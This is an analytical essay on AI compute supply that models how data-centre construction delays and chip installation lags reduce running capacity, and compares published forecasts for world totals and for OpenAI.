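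Its weakness is that a sold chip may not be working yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to go into service, about 16 million were running by then. If they take six months, about 12 million were.

The right lag to assume between Nvidia recording a sale and the chips running is uncertain. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to install, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when a server manufacturer takes the chips, well before a cloud company receives them, which would make the lag longer than the installation time.

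### Where the chips go when a building is late

A chip needs a powered, cooled place to run, so the scarcer of the two sets the limit:

working capacity = the smaller of (chips delivered, chips that powered space can hold)

The rule is exact for one building but approximate for the world, because a company with chips in one country may not be able to use a spare data hall in another.

If space is scarce, a late building leaves chips idle, as happened to CoreWeave in late 2025 while it waited for Denton. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's Chris Bryant warning that AI companies could end up "with too many chips and not enough operable server farms".

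When a site is late, its chips can go to another site that has room. Oracle may have done this in the winter of 2025–26, when it kept delivering capacity elsewhere while installation at Abilene had almost stopped. But it may have planned to send those chips to the other sites all along, and nobody publishes records of individual shipments changing destination.

A late building may also make no difference if its chips would have been late or unusable anyway. Early GB200 racks couldn't yet handle very large training runs, so the late opening of Abilene's first building probably set OpenAI back less than the dates suggest. The same could be true at Shackelford, which will probably use Rubin chips. Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July 2026, so even a building finished on time might have had no chips to install at first.

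It is hard to tell which of these is most common. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists a finding that points to scarce chips: advanced packaging (which joins processors to memory) and high-bandwidth memory limited chip production in 2025. But CoreWeave's chief executive said he couldn't get powered shells. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30 percent in early 2026, which fits either explanation because it reflects only a scarcity of working GPUs. The Wall Street Journal's Asa Fitch, quoted in The Week, found it curious that chipmakers weren't yet warning about delayed data centres. He suggested that they may not know how much capacity is idle.

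Chips and the space to install them were probably both scarce, but in different places. A chip shortage makes idle chips less likely, since a buyer without space for its chips can usually find someone who has it.

### What is growing, and how fast

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth per year | Observed period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 9 months | 2.5 times | Since 2024 |
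| Computing power of the largest site | 7 months | 3.3 times | Since August 2024 |
| IT power of the largest site | 10 months | 2.3 times | Since mid-2024 |

The sales trend, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, is based on chips that companies have already bought. Growth was much faster in 2023, at roughly six times a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin. There is also more recent evidence against a slowdown. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

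The same page puts one-year growth at 2.6 times for total computing capacity and 4.6 times for capacity to run AI agents. The second figure is higher because running agents depends heavily on memory and communication between chips. A forecast in H100-equivalents, which count only arithmetic, will therefore miss some of the growth in the number of agents companies can run.

The largest site's computing power grows faster than its electrical power because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI fitted the seven-month trend to ten past records, so the fit doesn't depend on future construction, but the sample is small. When Epoch AI randomly varied the records' sizes and dates within their likely errors, growth ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. The lower end is slightly below the growth in chip sales, so it isn't certain that the largest site is outgrowing the industry.

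The extension of that trend to April 2028 does depend on construction dates. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed five future records:

| Site | Projected date | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | June 2026 | 820,000 |
| Colossus 2 | July 2026 | 1.1 million |
| Goodnight | October 2027 | 2.0 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | November 2027 | 3.5 million |
| Meta Hyperion | January 2028 | 3.7 million |

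The first two have arrived and top the list of working sites in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI expects the record to grow little until the second half of 2027 and then return to the trend. But the fitted trend line reaches about 5.2 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, and Hyperion would be about 30 percent below that even if Meta finishes it on time. If Hyperion and Cedar Rapids were both six months late, the January 2028 record might be Goodnight's 2 million, about 60 percent below the trend line.

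Epoch AI has already pushed back some distant dates. The June list had the first phase at Shackelford running on 1 January 2027. By July, Epoch AI had moved that date to mid-August. In November 2025, it expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to open its first phase in March 2026 and to be complete by September 2027. The first phase was running by mid-April, only weeks late, but Epoch AI now expects completion in the second quarter of 2028, seven to nine months later than it had forecast.

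### What a delay does to exponential growth

Suppose capacity would double every nine months if every project arrived on time. If every project is late by the same amount, capacity at any date is what it would have been that much earlier:

capacity at month t = starting capacity × 2^((t − slip) ÷ 9)

If planned capacity doubles every nine months and every delivery slips by six months, running capacity at any date is 2^(−6/9), or 63 percent, of the on-time level. It still doubles every nine months, because a constant slip delays growth without changing its rate.

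The faster a company is growing, the further a delay leaves it below its planned computing power. OpenAI's computing power has recently quadrupled each year, or doubled every six months.

| Constant slip | Shortfall if capacity doubles every 9 months | Shortfall if it doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21% | 29% |
| 6 months | 37% | 50% |
| 9 months | 50% | 65% |
| 12 months | 60% | 75% |

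Cancellations can be converted into delays in the same way. If developers permanently lose half of all new capacity, the total ends up at half its planned level, as if it were nine months late, but still grows at the old rate.

Late capacity therefore lowers the total much less than cancelled capacity does. If half of all new capacity is six months late and the rest is on time, the total is about 18 percent below plan, equivalent to a delay of less than three months. A headline that half of capacity is "canceled or delayed" could mean a setback of about three months if that half is late, or nine months if it is cancelled.

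Late delivery slows growth only while slips are getting longer. If the average slip increases by 0.2 months each month, only 0.8 months' worth of planned growth arrives each month, and the doubling time rises from 9 months to about 11 (9 ÷ 0.8). Capacity then grows by a factor of 2.1 a year instead of 2.5. After two years, the slip has increased by almost five months, and capacity is 31 percent lower than if the slip had stayed the same.

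A period of lengthening delays can look like a permanent slowdown in capacity growth. If delays go from zero to six months over one year and then stop growing, capacity grows by a factor of only 1.6 that year, then by a factor of 2.5 again the next. A forecast that extrapolated from the slow year would be far too low.

This arithmetic applies to schedules. Subtracting the full slip from a trend in delivered capacity would count the usual delay twice, because past deliveries were late too and the trend already reflects that. Only a change in the usual delay would alter the forecast. A trend in chip sales does need correcting, by the time between a chip's sale and when it starts running. For the end of 2025, the formula gives 15.9 million H100-equivalents running with a three-month lag and 12.6 million with a six-month lag, close to Epoch AI's figures of 16 and 12 million.

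### Forecasts of the world total

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI progress that rests partly on a forecast of chip production. In a supplement, *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected packaging and memory to limit growth in chip production to 1.65 times a year. He also expected each unit of chip area to become 1.35 times as powerful each year, so total compute would grow about 2.25 times a year.

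Dean counts chips as available once companies have made them, and makes no separate allowance for buildings that are finished late. The table compares his totals with Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, extended to later years by assuming growth of 2.5 times a year.

| End of year | Dean's forecast | Chips sold | Running, 3-month lag | Running, 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million | 16 million | 12 million |
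| 2026 | 40 million | 50 million (extrapolated) | 40 million | 32 million |
| 2027 | 100 million | 125 million (extrapolated) | 99 million | 79 million |

Dean's forecast for 2025 was about 10 percent below the number of chips sold, but between 12 and 50 percent above the number running. He seems to have slightly underestimated production and left out installation time. The later rows are only extrapolations, but they show how these two errors could cancel, so his totals may turn out close to the number of chips running.

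Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025) had a much lower estimate of 64.8 million H100-equivalents, based on only three forecasters. At the current growth in sales, companies will have bought that many by about April 2027.

The extrapolation for 2027 also depends on data centers having enough power for the chips. With a three-month lag, about 60 million H100-equivalents would start running that year. They would need 27 gigawatts of IT power at the 0.45 kilowatts each that Epoch AI's figures imply for Shackelford's Rubin chips, or 49 gigawatts at Abilene's 0.81 kilowatts. The United States has received 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022. At that share, it would need between 19 and 35 gigawatts.

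SynMax expects US developers to complete only a little over 20 gigawatts of data centres in 2027, including those not built for AI. Even with the most efficient chips, AI would need nearly all of that capacity. The comparison is rough, because companies can also replace old chips in existing buildings, and SynMax may not be measuring IT power. But it suggests that a shortage of powered space could limit total AI compute in 2027, even if chip supply was the limit in 2025. Late buildings would then affect the world total more than they have so far.

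### Forecasts for OpenAI

Forecasts for a single company vary much more. OpenAI has disclosed that it had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Source | What it describes | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Third parties cited by Epoch AI | Capacity at the end of 2026 | 5–6 |
| FutureSearch | Capacity at the end of 2027 | 2.2 |
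| Dean | Leading AI company, end of 2027 | About 10 |
| OpenAI's internal forecast | Capacity in 2027 | "Low double-digit" |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Signed US contracts | 10 |

FutureSearch's *How many gigawatts of total AI data center capacity will OpenAI have* starts from Abilene's planned 1.2 gigawatts and adds first phases at Shackelford, Milam County and a few foreign sites. Its reasons for caution, such as slow transformer deliveries and typical build times of 18 to 36 months, are sensible, but its total leaves out most of the capacity OpenAI already had. At the end of 2025 Abilene had only two working buildings, so at least 1.6 of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts must have been elsewhere, mostly at sites that cloud companies run.

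FutureSearch's forecast for OpenAI has probably already proved too low. By September 2026, Oracle had delivered four more buildings at Abilene, which together have 412 megawatts of IT power. Added to the 1.9 gigawatts, that brings OpenAI's total to about 2.3 gigawatts, more than FutureSearch expected it to have 15 months later. The total would be lower only if OpenAI had given up capacity elsewhere.

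FutureSearch notes that the question is unclear about capacity hosted by Microsoft and CoreWeave. Its forecast of 2.2 gigawatts is plausible for Stargate sites alone. FutureSearch also treats the newer US sites as announced in May 2026, which leaves builders 19 months, although crews began clearing land at Shackelford in August 2025.

OpenAI's own forecast has the opposite weakness because it describes a plan. Epoch AI reads "low double-digit" as perhaps 12 gigawatts, which means capacity would have to grow 2.5-fold each year from 2025. If that plan ran six months late, OpenAI would have about 7.6 gigawatts at the end of 2027, still more than three times FutureSearch's figure.

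OpenAI's 10 gigawatts of contracts are weak evidence of how much compute it will have running in 2027. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reports that OpenAI had originally aimed to sign that much by 2029. It met that signing target early, but most of the capacity still has to be built. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead of schedule* adds that OpenAI added three of the ten gigawatts to its contracted total within 90 days, even though it rejected the Abilene expansion, paused its British project because of energy costs and dropped its Norwegian one.

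Dean's forecast for the leading company has held up well so far. He put OpenAI at about 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and expected the leader's compute to grow 3.4-fold each year, which implies about 1.6 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates 1.7 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.2 million.

### Lead times and money

Epoch AI predicted in its essay on lead times that growth in OpenAI's compute would slow from 2.2x a year, but this hasn't happened so far. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, OpenAI's spending on compute is now tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling.

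Renting probably explains much of the difference. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic is getting 1.43 gigawatts of IT capacity from five data-centre projects at once, so it doesn't have to wait for one developer to finish each site in turn. A company can also rent a site that is already running, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, which avoids the construction time but adds no new capacity worldwide.

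OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep increasing their share of the world's AI computing indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that together they used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and quadrupled their computing every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry builds, and construction delays would affect them directly. The slowdown Epoch AI predicted may therefore still come, but later than predicted.

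Epoch AI doesn't expect money to be the immediate limit. Its case study finds nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, including $34.5 billion for Google TPUs. Lenders will release that $34.5 billion in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so they don't have to fund equipment long before it exists, and a late delivery also delays the loan.

The Information reports the opposite view, that capital is now the main bottleneck. Its evidence includes a McKinsey projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, at a total cost of nearly $7 trillion. Both views could be right about different companies, because Google and Broadcom agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses on Anthropic's deals, while a smaller cloud company may have no such backer. The debt shows only that lenders will pay for construction. The $3.2 billion loan for one of the five sites carries 7.75 percent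 interest, which Epoch AI thinks partly reflects the risk of delay.

### Do late sites slow AI progress?

Computing is one of the main inputs to AI research, so with less of it, researchers run fewer or smaller experiments and find improvements more slowly, as Epoch AI argued in its essay on lead times. Shortages also affect customers. In April 2026, Anthropic's servers weren't keeping up with demand, and paying users ran into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* describes another response to shortages, giving users a smaller model by default.

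The prices companies pay to get compute sooner are further evidence that they consider delays costly. For example, Anthropic may be paying well above the usual price to rent Colossus from a direct competitor.

The main counterargument is that progress has recently sped up for reasons that seem to have little to do with new chips. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute don't explain this, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI itself.

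That estimate is the main reason the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in November; new data centres did not prompt the change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect an AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

The scenario's own record also shows that AI progress can be slower than predicted even when the compute forecast is nearly right. Dean's chip total for 2025 was close, but *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been only about 65 percent as fast as predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that estimate to 75 percent.

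But METR's finding only concerns why progress sped up. A company's progress could speed up without faster growth in computing and still depend on the growth it had. METR also removed the supporting evidence from the public version, so outsiders can't check the finding. Computing remains central to the group's model, which forecasts automated coding from the "effective compute" it requires, a measure that combines computing power with software efficiency.

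AIs that do research may make chips more valuable. Dean expected the leading company to devote 35 percent of its compute to experiments by the end of 2027, and only 5 to 10 percent to running the AIs that design them. If ideas become plentiful, the chips needed to test them could become the main limit, and a late data center would then slow progress more than it does today.

Better software can in principle make up for missing chips, but only to the extent that the shortage leads engineers to find savings they would otherwise have missed. To offset a 37 percent shortfall, a developer would need software 1.6 times as efficient, about the improvement ByteDance's engineers achieved during one training run. However, the developer would have wanted that improvement even if all the chips had arrived on time.

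Flexible use of power could reduce the shortage of space. *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) simulated three data centres on a standard test grid. Postponing some jobs and moving others between sites raised the capacity that could be connected without new power lines from 4.6 to 6.2 gigawatts. Most of the gain came from postponing work, which a company with expensive GPUs and impatient customers may be reluctant to do.

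Reallocation is the most reliable offset to late delivery for the world as a whole, but it doesn't help the company that loses the capacity. Microsoft now has the Abilene expansion that OpenAI turned down, and Epoch AI projects that the expansion will hold 1.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2027. A six-month delay there would affect only about 1 percent of the chips then running worldwide, but it could push a large Microsoft training run from 2027 to 2028.
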